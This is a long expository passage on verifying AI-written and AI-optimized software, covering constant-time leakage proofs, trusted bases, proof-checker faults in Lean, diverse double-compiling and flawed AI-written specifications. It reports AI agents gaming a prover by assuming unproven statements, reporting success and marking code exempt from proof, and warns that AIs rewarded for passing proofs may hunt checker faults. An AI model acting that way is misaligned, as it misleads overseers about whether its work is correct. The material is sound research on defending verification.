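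Some cells in Thompson's evolved circuit had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them at a constant value. They presumably acted through the power supply or some other electrical coupling. The circuit also worked less well in a different part of the same chip, and it was reliable only at temperatures close to those at which it had evolved.

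In effect, the specification was to give the right answer on one part of one chip at one temperature, and the search found a circuit that met it. Ordinary digital design rules out most such solutions because it uses a clock and checks circuits with a model of ideal gates, in which an unconnected cell can have no effect. An equivalence checker that used this model would not have accepted Thompson's circuit. Such solutions are more likely to pass if the only check is a measurement on real hardware. The GPU kernel with a data race that *LARK* could not verify is a comparable case in software.

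### Proofs that include leakage

One remedy is to specify what the program may reveal and include that in the proof. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025) do this in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*. In their model, each run produces a record of what an attacker might observe, separate from its inputs and outputs. This record includes the address of each memory read or write and the direction taken at each branch, but nothing about the numbers used in an addition.

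Suppose a program reads a username u, which is public, and a passphrase s, which is secret. The specification says that there is a single function f such that, for every u and every s,

leakage = f(u).

Since the same f has to work for every passphrase, the leakage cannot depend on s. The order of the words matters because if f could be chosen after seeing s, it could be a function that always returns s, and the specification would permit a program that leaks the passphrase.

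Once f is fixed, the rule applies to each run separately, so it behaves like a trace property and ordinary refinement preserves it. The compiler only has to ensure that the compiled program's leakage is a function of the source program's leakage. If the source program's leakage depends only on the username, so does the compiled program's. Requiring the compiler to preserve the leakage itself would rule out nearly every optimization.

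Choices left to the compiler need extra care. For example, the source language does not specify where in memory a temporary buffer goes, and the program leaks the buffer's address whenever it uses the buffer. The compiler may choose any free address, but the choice must not depend on the passphrase. Conoly and colleagues handle such choices and carry their proofs from a C-like language down to RISC-V machine code. Nobody has to trust the compiler, but the proof still assumes that the processor leaks only what the model lists.

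Namjoshi and Tabajara propose translation validation for security. The compiler produces a witness, which describes how the states of the old and new programs correspond. A solver then checks that every leak in the new program has a match in the old one. This method would also suit AI-written optimizations, since the AI could supply the witness.

Another option is to define a specification as a set of permitted programs instead of a set of permitted runs, as Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* describes. Each refinement step removes programs from the set. If the specification requires that outputs not depend on the secret, the set excludes the program that prints the secret, and no later step can bring it back. The same method can express a limit on memory use or a ban on low-level leaks. But such a specification includes more detail about the implementation, so people have more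 to read and the optimizer has less freedom.

### Compilers that keep or create constant time

Programmers can also use a compiler that does not break their protections. According to Barthe, researchers have proved that a version of CompCert preserves constant time, as does the compiler for Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code. Neither compiler needed much change. Researchers have since extended the Jasmin compiler to overwrite the memory that a sensitive function used before the function returns, so that keys are not left there.

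Few people use such compilers for ordinary software. They support fewer processors and produce slower code, according to Schneider and colleagues. Adding this protection to LLVM would make it available to many more programs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) proposes a select operation that LLVM's optimizations must not change at any stage between source code and machine code. LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, a proposed change from March 2026, describes how C programmers would use it. Programmers would still have to use the operation everywhere it is needed.

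A compiler can also add protections that the programmer left out. For example, a loop that compares a typed password with the real one might stop at the first wrong letter. An eight-letter lowercase password has about 209 billion possibilities, but an attacker who can measure how long the loop runs can find the letters one at a time, in at most 208 attempts. Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026) modified the CompCert compiler to remove such early exits. The programmer marks the secrets, an analysis finds everything that depends on them, and the compiler rewrites the affected code so it always runs the same instructions.

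They tried this on software for an electronic door lock that uses the encryption standard AES. Its decryption routine calls a multiplication function 144 times per block, and the function returned early if one of its inputs was 0. If the inputs are random bytes, this happens at least once in about 43 percent of blocks. The change removed the early return, and the standard deviation of the measured running time fell from 78.8 to 19.3 cycles.

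Whether the new code counts as constant-time depends on how one models the processor. Ganz and colleagues calculated the shortest and longest possible running time under several models, in thousands of cycles:

| Model of the processor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Every instruction takes one cycle, with a fixed delay for memory | 64.1 to 105.6 | 200.1 |
| Includes an instruction cache | 56.9 to 84.0 | 144.5 to 148.7 |
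| Includes a data cache | 142.7 to 335.5 | 452.0 to 556.1 |
| Ignores memory; multiplication takes 5 cycles | 18.9 to 36.2 | 67.3 |
| Ignores memory; multiplication takes 2 to 7 cycles | 18.9 to 38.5 | 63.8 to 69.6 |

In the models without caches and with fixed instruction times, the hardened code takes exactly the same time in every case. In the other models, its running time still varies. Measurements on the real processor also showed signs of a leak until the researchers changed the program to touch every part of its lookup tables each time. They conclude that the hardened code is probably safe against timing attacks, although its running time is not constant down to the cycle. The protection also made the code considerably slower.

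### A verified library that tests for leaks separately

Microsoft is gradually moving SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that provides the encryption for Windows, from C to Rust. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of the library's Rust code and of experimental additions to it. The proofs and supporting definitions take up 237,000 lines of Lean.

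The researchers copied the specifications from public standards into Lean as literally as they could, so that a person can compare the two line by line. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean. AI agents then write the proofs, and Lean checks them. Adding another algorithm now takes about a week of agent work and a few days of human review. Early in the project, one component took about six months.

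The theorems prove that the code computes what the standard requires and never stops with an internal error. They do not cover side-channel leaks, although the programmers wrote the code in constant-time style. SymCrypt's developers test compiled programs for these leaks using tools that run them on many inputs or analyze their possible paths. Ho and colleagues describe this as informal protection against known side channels on 64-bit PC processors. The functional proofs also cover ARM processors.

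A short function from the paper illustrates the gap. It reduces a number x below 6,658 to its remainder after division by 3,329. It multiplies x by 1,290,168, divides by 2^32 and rounds down to get a quotient q, then returns x − 3,329q. For x = 5,000, q is 1 and the result is 1,671. The function contains no branch, but an agent could replace it with "if x is at least 3,329, subtract 3,329", which branches on x, and prove the same theorem. In the algorithm that uses this function, x can depend on a secret. The only safeguards against this change would be the programmers' discipline and the later tests.

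Testing the compiled program for leaks takes the compiler's changes into account, which a proof about the source code does not, but it can miss leaks. Proving that the code computes the right function and relying on tests to find leaks makes sense for a library whose experts know what to avoid. It would be riskier when an AI rewrites a lot of code for speed, because the proof mainly guards against functional errors, and the AI is more likely to introduce a leak that goes unnoticed.

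### Can the list of properties be complete?

Clarkson and Schneider point out that every property of a set of traces is a hyperproperty by definition, so their language can express any rule about such a set. But someone has to decide what the traces contain, and a rule can't cover an effect that the traces don't record.

The rules of constant-time programming have had to expand for this reason. At first they covered branches and memory addresses. Some versions also cover instructions whose duration depends on the numbers they operate on, such as the multiplication in the last row of the table above. Schneider and colleagues left such instructions out of their study. In 2018, researchers published the Spectre attacks, which can extract secrets even from code that follows all these rules.

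Spectre exploits the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. A program may check that a position lies within a list before reading from that position. While waiting for the result of the check, the processor may predict that the position is valid and read ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but it may already have read a secret from outside the list, which the source code never does, and used it in a way that changes the cache.

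*VellSSLH* (Priya, 2026) extends the proofs to this case. The compiler keeps a flag that records whether the processor has guessed wrong, and it combines values at risk with the flag so that all their bits become 1 after a wrong guess. A verified checker confirms that the protected code leaks nothing in a model that includes wrong guesses. The protection added 1.86 percent to the running time of one common key-exchange algorithm. The proof applies to LLVM's internal code, and extending it to the finished program requires further assumptions about the last stage of the compiler and the hardware. The model covers only one kind of Spectre attack.

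Longer lists are also harder to enforce. In *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018) rank the guarantees a compiler could give when its output runs alongside hostile code. To preserve rules about single runs, the compiler must protect the program's data from tampering. To preserve rules that compare runs, it must also hide the data, and to preserve rules that compare different programs, it must hide the code as well. They think no single guarantee suits every use, and expect developers to weigh security against efficiency in each case.

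An incomplete list is more dangerous with an optimizer than with a human programmer who has no special reason to change the protections. If an optimizer has to preserve only the outputs, it can treat nearly every protection in this section as unnecessary work. Erasing a key, comparing the rest of a password after the first wrong letter, and doing a multiplication whose result the program discards all take time without changing the output. A search for faster code will tend to remove these steps, and an equivalence checker will approve the changes. People who let an AI optimize cryptographic code therefore need to state the leakage rules before the search begins, or exclude the sensitive routines from it.

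## What if the checker, or code outside the proof, is wrong?

A proof can cover both outputs and leakage and still fail to protect the people who rely on it. The program that checked the proof may have a bug, or the compiler may translate the proved source code incorrectly. Everything that must be correct for the proof to hold for the running system is called the trusted base. Tracing a single theorem down to the machine shows what the trusted base includes.

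### From a theorem to a running program

In early 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved properties of the result with little human guidance. The main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns exactly the original data. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, the size limit only helped the AI finish the proof. In a later version, shown in slides from Lean, the caller chooses the limit. The theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, but lean-zip also passed zlib's existing tests.

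The theorem holds for a program on somebody's laptop only if every part of this chain is right:

| Step | What has to be correct |
|---|---|
| People state the theorem | The statement and the definitions it uses |
| Lean checks the proof | The kernel, or another proof checker |
| Lean turns the functions into machine code | Lean's compiler and LLVM |
| The program requests memory and reads files | Lean's runtime, a body of C++ code |
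| The program calls other code | Everything without a proof, such as a file parser |
| The machine runs the program | The operating system and the processor |

Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can stop at the second row. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that they need to trust only one proof checker, which they can choose themselves. Anyone who runs a verified Lean program must also trust the compiler, the runtime, LLVM and any other code that the program includes. People who let an AI optimize software want to run the result, so every row applies to them.

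### What 105 million runs found

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, reports what happened when a Claude agent attacked lean-zip. kirancodes first removed the theorems and the documentation, so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, which ran the library on altered inputs 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours, while other tools watched for memory errors. It found none in the verified Lean code, but it did find two faults elsewhere.

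One bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, with the first 24 for a header. It computed the sum as a 64-bit number, so for n = 2^64 − 1 the result wrapped around to 23. The runtime then copied a file's contents into a block too small even for the header and overwrote whatever came after it. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this bug, so it could affect programs unrelated to compression.

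The other fault was in lean-zip's ZIP archive parser, which no theorem covered. A ZIP archive records the size of each file in it. The parser requested that much memory without checking the figure against the archive's real size, so a 156-byte archive that listed several exabytes of contents crashed the program. The usual unzip program makes this check. The missing check also let a crafted archive reach the fault in the runtime.

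kirancodes considers the absence of errors in the verified code the remarkable part, since other zlib implementations have had memory faults for decades. On this reading, verification worked wherever the agents applied it. A commenter on Hacker News objected that a verified system had turned out to have several bugs. Users run the whole program, and an attacker needs only one fault anywhere in it.

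Both readings are fair, but the argument for leaving code unread holds only if the whole program is safe. The clean result is also partly due to the language. The round-trip theorem covers only the decompression of data that lean-zip compressed, while five of the six parts under attack read files that could contain anything. Those parts were protected from memory errors mostly by Lean's type system, which stops ordinary code from reading outside an array but not from requesting too much memory.

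The 2011 tests of C compilers by Yang and colleagues give a cleaner comparison. In CompCert, the optimizer had a machine-checked proof but the front end, which reads the C source, did not. Using Csmith, their generator of random programs, the researchers found faults in the front end but none in the proved optimizations in about six years of processor time. They also found a gap in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. The description omitted the 16-bit limit on numbers in one kind of instruction, so CompCert could produce an invalid instruction, which the assembler, the next tool to run, rejected.

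Code outside the proof can also cause failures without any attack. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), a polemic against the company CE Labs, describes one case in libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company advertises as formally verified. In November 2025, a user reported that the same seed gave different keys and signatures on two machines. One machine's processor lacked a special instruction, and the unverified code that replaced it passed on the wrong arguments. In another case, a verified decryption routine correctly reported a damaged message, but the unverified code around it crashed. CE Labs answered that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, but Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes this.

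### How Lean came to accept a false proof

The fault in Lean's runtime affected only running programs, and the round-trip theorem was still true. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a fault that could also produce false theorems.

Some Lean functions have two versions: a logical definition, which proofs use, and faster compiled code, which programs run. The two versions gave different results for a low-level function that extracts a piece of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely high position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original text.

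This would not matter to a proof that uses only the definition. But Lean also has a proof command, native_decide, for statements that a program can test. It compiles the test, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. People use it when the kernel would take too long to do the same calculation. Trail of Bits proved in the ordinary way that the piece was empty, and with native_decide that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof".

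Any statement follows from such a contradiction. If the piece is empty, then "the piece is empty or Fermat's Last Theorem holds" is true. Since the piece is also not empty, Fermat's Last Theorem must hold. Lean's editor showed its usual blue check marks next to this argument. The theorem is true, but the same trick would have proved that a routine returning an empty list is equivalent to a correct sort.

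The kernel correctly checked that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but one of the axioms was false. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and for this one the list contained the three standard axioms and a fourth with native_decide in its name. According to Lean's reference manual, independent checkers cannot confirm a proof that relies on such an axiom, because they have no access to the Lean compiler.

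A theorem that uses native_decide therefore has a much larger trusted base, which includes the compiler, the runtime and the assumption that every fast replacement in Lean's libraries is equivalent to its definition. This incorrect replacement, like the others, was an optimized implementation of a reference program, which is exactly the kind of change that an equivalence proof is meant to check.

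Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report, and corrected the remaining disagreement within five days. But the risk also affects practical projects. Philipp points out that the verification of Microsoft's SymCrypt by Ho and colleagues uses native_decide and a similar command, so part of that verification depends on Lean's compiler.

The kernel itself failed in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, which exploited a fault in how the kernel handles certain data types. An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted it, because nanoda had an unrelated fault and a single proof could exploit both (Lean, 2026). The developers said they pushed a fix within an hour of the report, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Six days earlier,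 Lean had released a fix for a different kernel fault, which a researcher had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026).

Openwall (2026) quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, predicting that "this is going to keep happening" because AIs are so good at exploiting such faults. An AI rewarded for every proof that passes has a reason to look for them, and it may soon find a fault that no honest user would meet in decades.

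### What AI-built systems still trust

Two projects by the same researcher list the trusted base of software that AI agents wrote and verified. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) presents a collection of security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language for programs that need proofs. The collection includes encryption routines, secure network connections and a chat client. It has about 78,000 lines of code, and the prover had to establish 49,280 statements about it. For most modules, the proofs show only that the code cannot overflow a number, read outside an array or fail in similar ways. Some simpler parts, such as the hash functions, also have proofs that they compute the right function.

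Philipp's list of what must still be right includes:

- the agents' specifications, which people compared with the published standards;
- the compiler, which is based on GCC and has no proof;
- the code that fetches random numbers and handles network connections, which the prover does not examine;
- the other tools and the tests.

Timing leaks are also outside the proofs, and Philipp only tests for them.

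The agents sometimes made this list longer without permission. When one agent could not prove some statements about an encryption module, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp forbade this, and the agent then marked many pieces of code as exempt from proof. Banning such exemptions completely is impractical because the network code needs them. People who rely on such a system therefore have to check the finished code for assumptions and exemptions, since the prover's final report can be clean even when the code contains them.

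The second project, from November 2026, deals with the solvers that many provers depend on. Verus, which verifies programs in Rust, accepts a program when the solver z3 reports that no counterexample exists. If z3 is wrong, Verus accepts a faulty program. Philipp had AI agents change z3 so that it writes out a certificate, a list of reasoning steps that a much smaller program can check. Suppose a solver has found that these four conditions cannot all hold:

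1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate's first step is that x follows from conditions 1 and 2, because if x were false, y would have to be both true and false. Its second step is that x and condition 3 make y true, which contradicts condition 4. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker never has to search. For 20 Rust packages, checking all 3,726 of z3's answers and the last step of Verus's translation took about as long as Verus had taken to verify the packages.

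This removed z3 from the trusted base, but much remained. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of proofs and verified Rust code. People have to review about 5,100 lines of specifications. About 9,800 more lines must be correct but have neither a proof nor human review. Most of them read input files, print results and enforce the rules. Philipp checks the parsers with tests and, in most cases, a second implementation. The proof assistant Isabelle, several compilers and the part of Verus that reads Rust must also be correct. Philipp knows of three faults in that part of Verus, each of which lets Verus accept a false statement. They do not affect the project's results, because a checker that doesn't depend on Verus also accepts every certificate.

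The code that prints the verdict can also be wrong. The agents tested their work by introducing deliberate mistakes, and one altered checker printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. It still passed verification because the proof covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. Philipp then extended the proof to cover the choice of message and froze the short piece of code that prints it.

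A checker can also misread its input. Drat-trim, a well-known checker for solver certificates, reads a number with a leading zero in base eight, so it takes 010 to mean 8. If a file requires variable 8 to be true and variable 010, meaning 10, to be false, drat-trim applies both requirements to variable 8 and accepts a proof that they conflict, although they don't. Philipp's comparisons found faults in three proof checkers and five solvers.

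### Small kernels and several checkers

The oldest remedy is to keep the checker small enough for people to read in full. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes the ideal kernel as a few thousand lines. A small kernel keeps the AI and the proof automation out of the trusted base. It can still contain mistakes, as the events of July 2026 showed, and it doesn't protect against errors in the compiler or the runtime.

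A second remedy is to run several independent checkers. Lean's reference manual treats unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. People write the theorem in a file that the AI does not control. The tool builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment and confirms that it proves exactly the same theorem. It also allows only approved axioms, a restriction that would have ruled out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In its strictest mode, it also passes the proof to several kernels by different developers. Users still have to trust Lean's logic, the tool, the isolation and the statement of the theorem, and to assume that no single fault affects all the kernels.

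Using several checkers helps a great deal against accidental errors. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about one faulty proof in a million gets past both. Extra checkers help less against a search for proofs that pass, because the search needs only one fault in each checker and a proof that triggers both, as in the Collatz case.

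The mistakes may also be related. Knight and Leveson showed in 1986 that programs written separately from the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs. Philipp's agents wrote two checkers for most kinds of certificate, using different proof tools and compilers, so one compiler bug should affect only one of them. But nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and those who wrote the second checker could read the definitions behind the first. Philipp suggests having a different family of models write one checker in each pair.

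### Checkers with proofs of their own

People can also prove that a checker is correct. Carneiro did this for parts of Lean4Lean, an independent Lean kernel, and the work exposed a fault that could have let false theorems through. Lean now comes with two verified kernels in addition to Lean4Lean and nanoda.

A proof that a checker is correct must itself be checked. *A self-verifying theorem prover*, a 2009 thesis, does this with a series of eleven checkers. The first accepts only the most basic steps of logic and is simple enough for people to judge by reading it. They can then use it to verify a more capable checker, which accepts shorter proofs, and so on up to the eleventh. People still have to trust the first checker and the machine it runs on. They must also accept the logic itself, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

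A proof about a checker's source code does not cover the compiler, so some projects also use a verified compiler. The guarantee for one certificate checker, cake_lpr, extends to its machine code. Philipp's Rust checker ran about eight times as fast, but it relies on the ordinary Rust compiler. Both guarantees depend on the processor working correctly.

### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

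Compilers pose a special problem because many of them compile themselves. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how to hide a backdoor in such a compiler. An attacker first changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it makes that program accept a secret password too. The attacker then makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source code. After compiling this version once, the attacker restores the original source. The backdoor is now only in the executable, which adds it to every new version of the compiler it compiles, so neither reading the source nor proving it correct would reveal the backdoor.

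David A. Wheeler gave an answer in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Let S be the compiler's source code, A the suspect executable, and T an unrelated compiler.

1. Compile S with T. The result, B, contains different machine instructions from A, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as S prescribes.
2. Compile S with B, which gives C.
3. Compare C with A, byte for byte.

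If A is clean, A and B both carry out the instructions in S, so they produce the same output from the same input. Compiling S with A reproduces A, so compiling S with B must also give A, and C is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's trap and T does not, C lacks the trap and differs from A. The method works only if compiling the same source always gives the same output, so the compiler must not, for example, write the current time into its output. Wheeler later applied the method successfully to GCC and used it to detect a trap deliberately placed in a Lisp compiler.

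T can have bugs and even traps, as long as they do not affect this compilation in the same way as the trap in A. People must also trust the program that compares the files and the machine that runs all three steps. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so it would not reveal an ordinary bug or an openly written trap in S.

AI should make a second compiler easier to get, since Carlini's agents wrote a compiler in two weeks. But if the same model wrote both compilers, it would be hard to argue that they are unrelated. Somebody would also still have to read S or prove it correct.

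## Can the specification stay in human hands?

A trustworthy checker still needs a specification to check against, but *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) notes that developers rarely write formal ones. They have the code, some tests and some documents. The code determines every output, including accidental details such as the order of ties. Tests specify the outputs for a few inputs. Documents describe the purpose in ordinary language, which can often be read in several ways.

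*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A language model typically picks the first reading without asking.

Writing the missing specification takes experts a long time. For *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote one for each of the 164 exercises in HumanEval, a standard collection of short Python problems. This took them several person-weeks, despite their years of experience with proof assistants. They probably spent an hour or more per exercise, on functions a programmer can write in minutes. These exercises also have clear right answers. For a messaging app or a game, people would first have to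 agree on what counts as correct, and then describe the databases and outside services the program relies on.

People may therefore want to let an AI write the specification too. If they do, staying in charge depends on being able to tell a good specification from a bad one.

### Specifications that allow too much

If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets it. The obvious repairs leave gaps of their own. For the input 3, 1, 3, the right output is 1, 3, 3, but most of these specifications allow others:

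| Requirements | Wrong outputs they allow |
|---|---|
| In order | The empty list; 7; 2, 5 |
| In order, as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, every element taken from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| In order, as long as the input, exactly the same set of values | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, every value as often as in the input | None |

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) defines three kinds of specification. A specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it allows more than one output for some input. It is vacuous if it allows no inputs, in which case every program meets it. For example, a specification that applies only to lists of negative length is vacuous.

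A weak specification may be good enough if the help desk doesn't care whether Ann or Cy comes first. But a strong one, such as "largest number first", can determine the output completely and still be the opposite of what people wanted.

Weak specifications also occur in serious projects. The specification for IronFleet, a distributed system with a machine-checked proof, did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Silva and colleagues recount that other researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the faulty system still passed verification.

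### An AI drafts and a person approves

Farchi, a researcher at IBM, tried this division of labour on a simulated bank in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026). Farchi wrote the rules for transfers in ordinary language with some mathematics. ChatGPT looked for ambiguities, drafted proofs and wrote the Python code, which Farchi did not read line by line. The central rule was that the total amount of money never changes. A transfer of an amount f between accounts changes the total by −f + f = 0. Adding scheduled transfers increased the program from 106 lines to 265, but the rule and its proof stayed the same.

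When Farchi asked ChatGPT for a proof, it pointed out two problems. The formula for the total added up accounts instead of their balances, and the rules left open whether a balance could become negative.

ChatGPT also made a serious mistake when it translated the rules into Z, a formal notation. Its version named a user and an account to debit but didn't require the account to belong to that user, so it allowed transfers out of other people's accounts. The proof didn't expose the mistake, because theft doesn't change the total. Farchi noticed the omission on review and restored the requirement.

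Another gap seems to remain, because the published rules do not require the two accounts to be different. If someone transfers 30 from an account that holds 100 to the same account, the rules require the new balance to be both 70 and 130. A program that read both balances first and then wrote both new ones could leave 130 in the account, creating money. The proof does not cover this case because it treats the two accounts as separate terms in the sum. Farchi's program also compared the totals before and after every transfer, and they always matched, so the generated code presumably avoids the problem.

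Farchi admits that the proofs concern only the specification and that nobody proved the code conforms to it. The comparisons of totals cover only the transfers that occurred, and the same person wrote the rules and judged the results. The case study is useful evidence about how an AI and a person can improve a specification together, but it doesn't justify leaving the code unread.

### What the reviewer has to be able to read

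A person who approves a specification has to work out which inputs it covers, what each clause rules out, how it defines its terms, and what is missing. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It required that every element of the result be in both lists and that none appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The corrected version also requires every element that is in both lists to be in the result, which in Dafny means changing one symbol, from `==>` (implies) to `<==>` (if and only if).

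In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its output, to test how well they could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. The programmers recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, which is about as good as guessing. Their confidence averaged around 4 out of 5 for both kinds. More experienced programmers did no better. Explanations in plain English did not help overall, and explanations that left something out made people more confident.

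One of the worst results again involved the common elements of two lists. Only 10 percent of the participants who judged the faulty assertion saw that it was wrong. It requires the result to equal a sorted list of the elements of the first list that are also in the second list and occur exactly once in the result. It therefore rejects the correct answer whenever a common element appears twice in the first list. It also accepts an empty result for every input, because nothing occurs exactly once in an empty list, so the assertion compares two empty lists.

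The participants spent only about two minutes on each question, so a careful reviewer could do better. But training may not be enough. *STL* (2023), an experiment with formal rules about how a system behaves over time, found that such rules are not inherently readable and that experts overestimated their readability.

Human review still finds errors that proofs miss. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports 14 specification errors in a test set of 300 problems. Nine of them were found only by reviewers, each after a machine had checked a proof of the wrong statement.

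### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Silva and colleagues examined 218 short Dafny methods for which two older models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, had written both the code and the specifications. All 218 had passed the verifier, but 51 of the specifications (23 percent) were weak, including 19 that human annotators had labelled strong. In a larger collection, a newer model was supposed to write a strong specification for each problem, but 70.2 percent of the specifications in single-method files were weak.

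One concerned a function that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the function correctly returns 462. The specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a function that always returned 0 would also have passed.

More recent models still write weak specifications. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of Python specifications that GPT-5 wrote for HumanEval. Of the specifications that accepted the reference solution in every test, only 39.5 percent also rejected every deliberately broken version.

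Some low scores exaggerate the problem. Yang and colleagues tested six models from 2025 or earlier, and only 28 percent of the best model's specifications passed. But a specification passed only if a language model could prove that it accepted all the test cases, and the model writing the proofs could do this for only 30 percent of expert-written specifications. Many of the other failures were syntax errors, which do no harm because the proof assistant rejects them. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that only a small fraction of its AI-written specifications contradicted themselves.

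A more worrying fault is a specification that copies a bug from the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a C program that violated it, without mentioning the bug. The program should fail verification against a faithful specification. Only about a quarter of the attempts clearly produced such a specification. Most of the others were malformed, wrong in some other way, or too complicated to classify.

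The faulty program rarely passed. For GPT-5.5, it passed 33 of 727 well-formed specifications. In 27 of these cases, the specification described the faulty program's behavior instead of the required behavior, so a reviewer who compared it with the code would find that they agreed. In the other six, the specification was merely too weak.

This is a particular risk in optimization, where the code usually exists before the specification. When the models had to work out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone, before seeing the program, they produced 680 faithful specifications in 2,709 attempts, barely more than the 676 they produced without this step. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so these results may understate what current systems can do.

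### How a machine can find the gaps

One way to test a specification is to put deliberate faults in the code and check whether verification fails. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that switches a letter between lower and upper case. An AI-written specification covered only lower-case letters and required only that the result be some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q". The verifier accepted this specification, and it also accepted "ensures true", which every program meets. Among programs with deliberate faults, verification failed for 36 percent under the AI-written specification, compared with 94 percent under an exact one. Under "ensures true" it failed for 9 percent, and only because the verifier could not complete an unrelated check.

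An altered program can also pass verification because the alteration didn't change its behaviour. Silva and colleagues therefore run the original and the altered program on many inputs. If both pass verification but give different outputs for some input, the specification is certainly weak, and anyone can confirm this by running both on that input. In the ladder example, the evidence is one ladder for which the programs output 462 and 0. Their tool automatically found such evidence for 92 percent of the weak specifications.

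The same idea works for hardware. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) inserts faults into a circuit and returns any undetected faults to the model, which has to strengthen its assertions. *SpecRL* (2026) instead generates plausible wrong outputs and measures how many a specification rejects.

Another method is to prove that the specification allows exactly what the code returns. An ordinary proof shows only that the specification allows whatever the code returns. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) adds a proof that it allows nothing else. Suppose a function should return the larger of a and b, but its specification requires only that the result be at least a. For a = 2 and b = 5, the specification allows 2 and 9 as well as the correct answer, 5, so the added proof fails. Requiring the result to be at least b as well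 rules out 2 but not 9. The proof succeeds only after somebody also requires the result to be either a or b.

If both proofs succeed, the code and the specification describe the same function, but that function may not be the one the user wanted. An AI that misunderstood "remove duplicates" could write a program and a specification that agree with each other. Zeng and colleagues therefore translate the specification back into ordinary language for the user to confirm.

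Having a model write the specification several times and taking the most common version is also unreliable, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. On one problem, Dai and colleagues found that 8 of 30 attempts gave the same wrong specification and only 5 were correct. They instead had the model write the specification in two artificial notations, designed so that it could not build the formula the same way in both, and accepted the result only if a solver proved the two versions equivalent. On two benchmarks, the accepted specifications that allowed all the correct answers rejected 98.6 and 96.2 percent of faulty programs, compared with 92.8 and 78.3 percent for the best competing method.

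None of these methods can determine what the user wants, so somebody has to ask. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which they give different outputs, and asks the user whether one of those outputs is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent with the tool. The study was small, and the tool can't ask about a misunderstanding that all its candidates share. But most people find it easier to answer a question about one example than to judge a formula.

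### Can a valid proof mislead?

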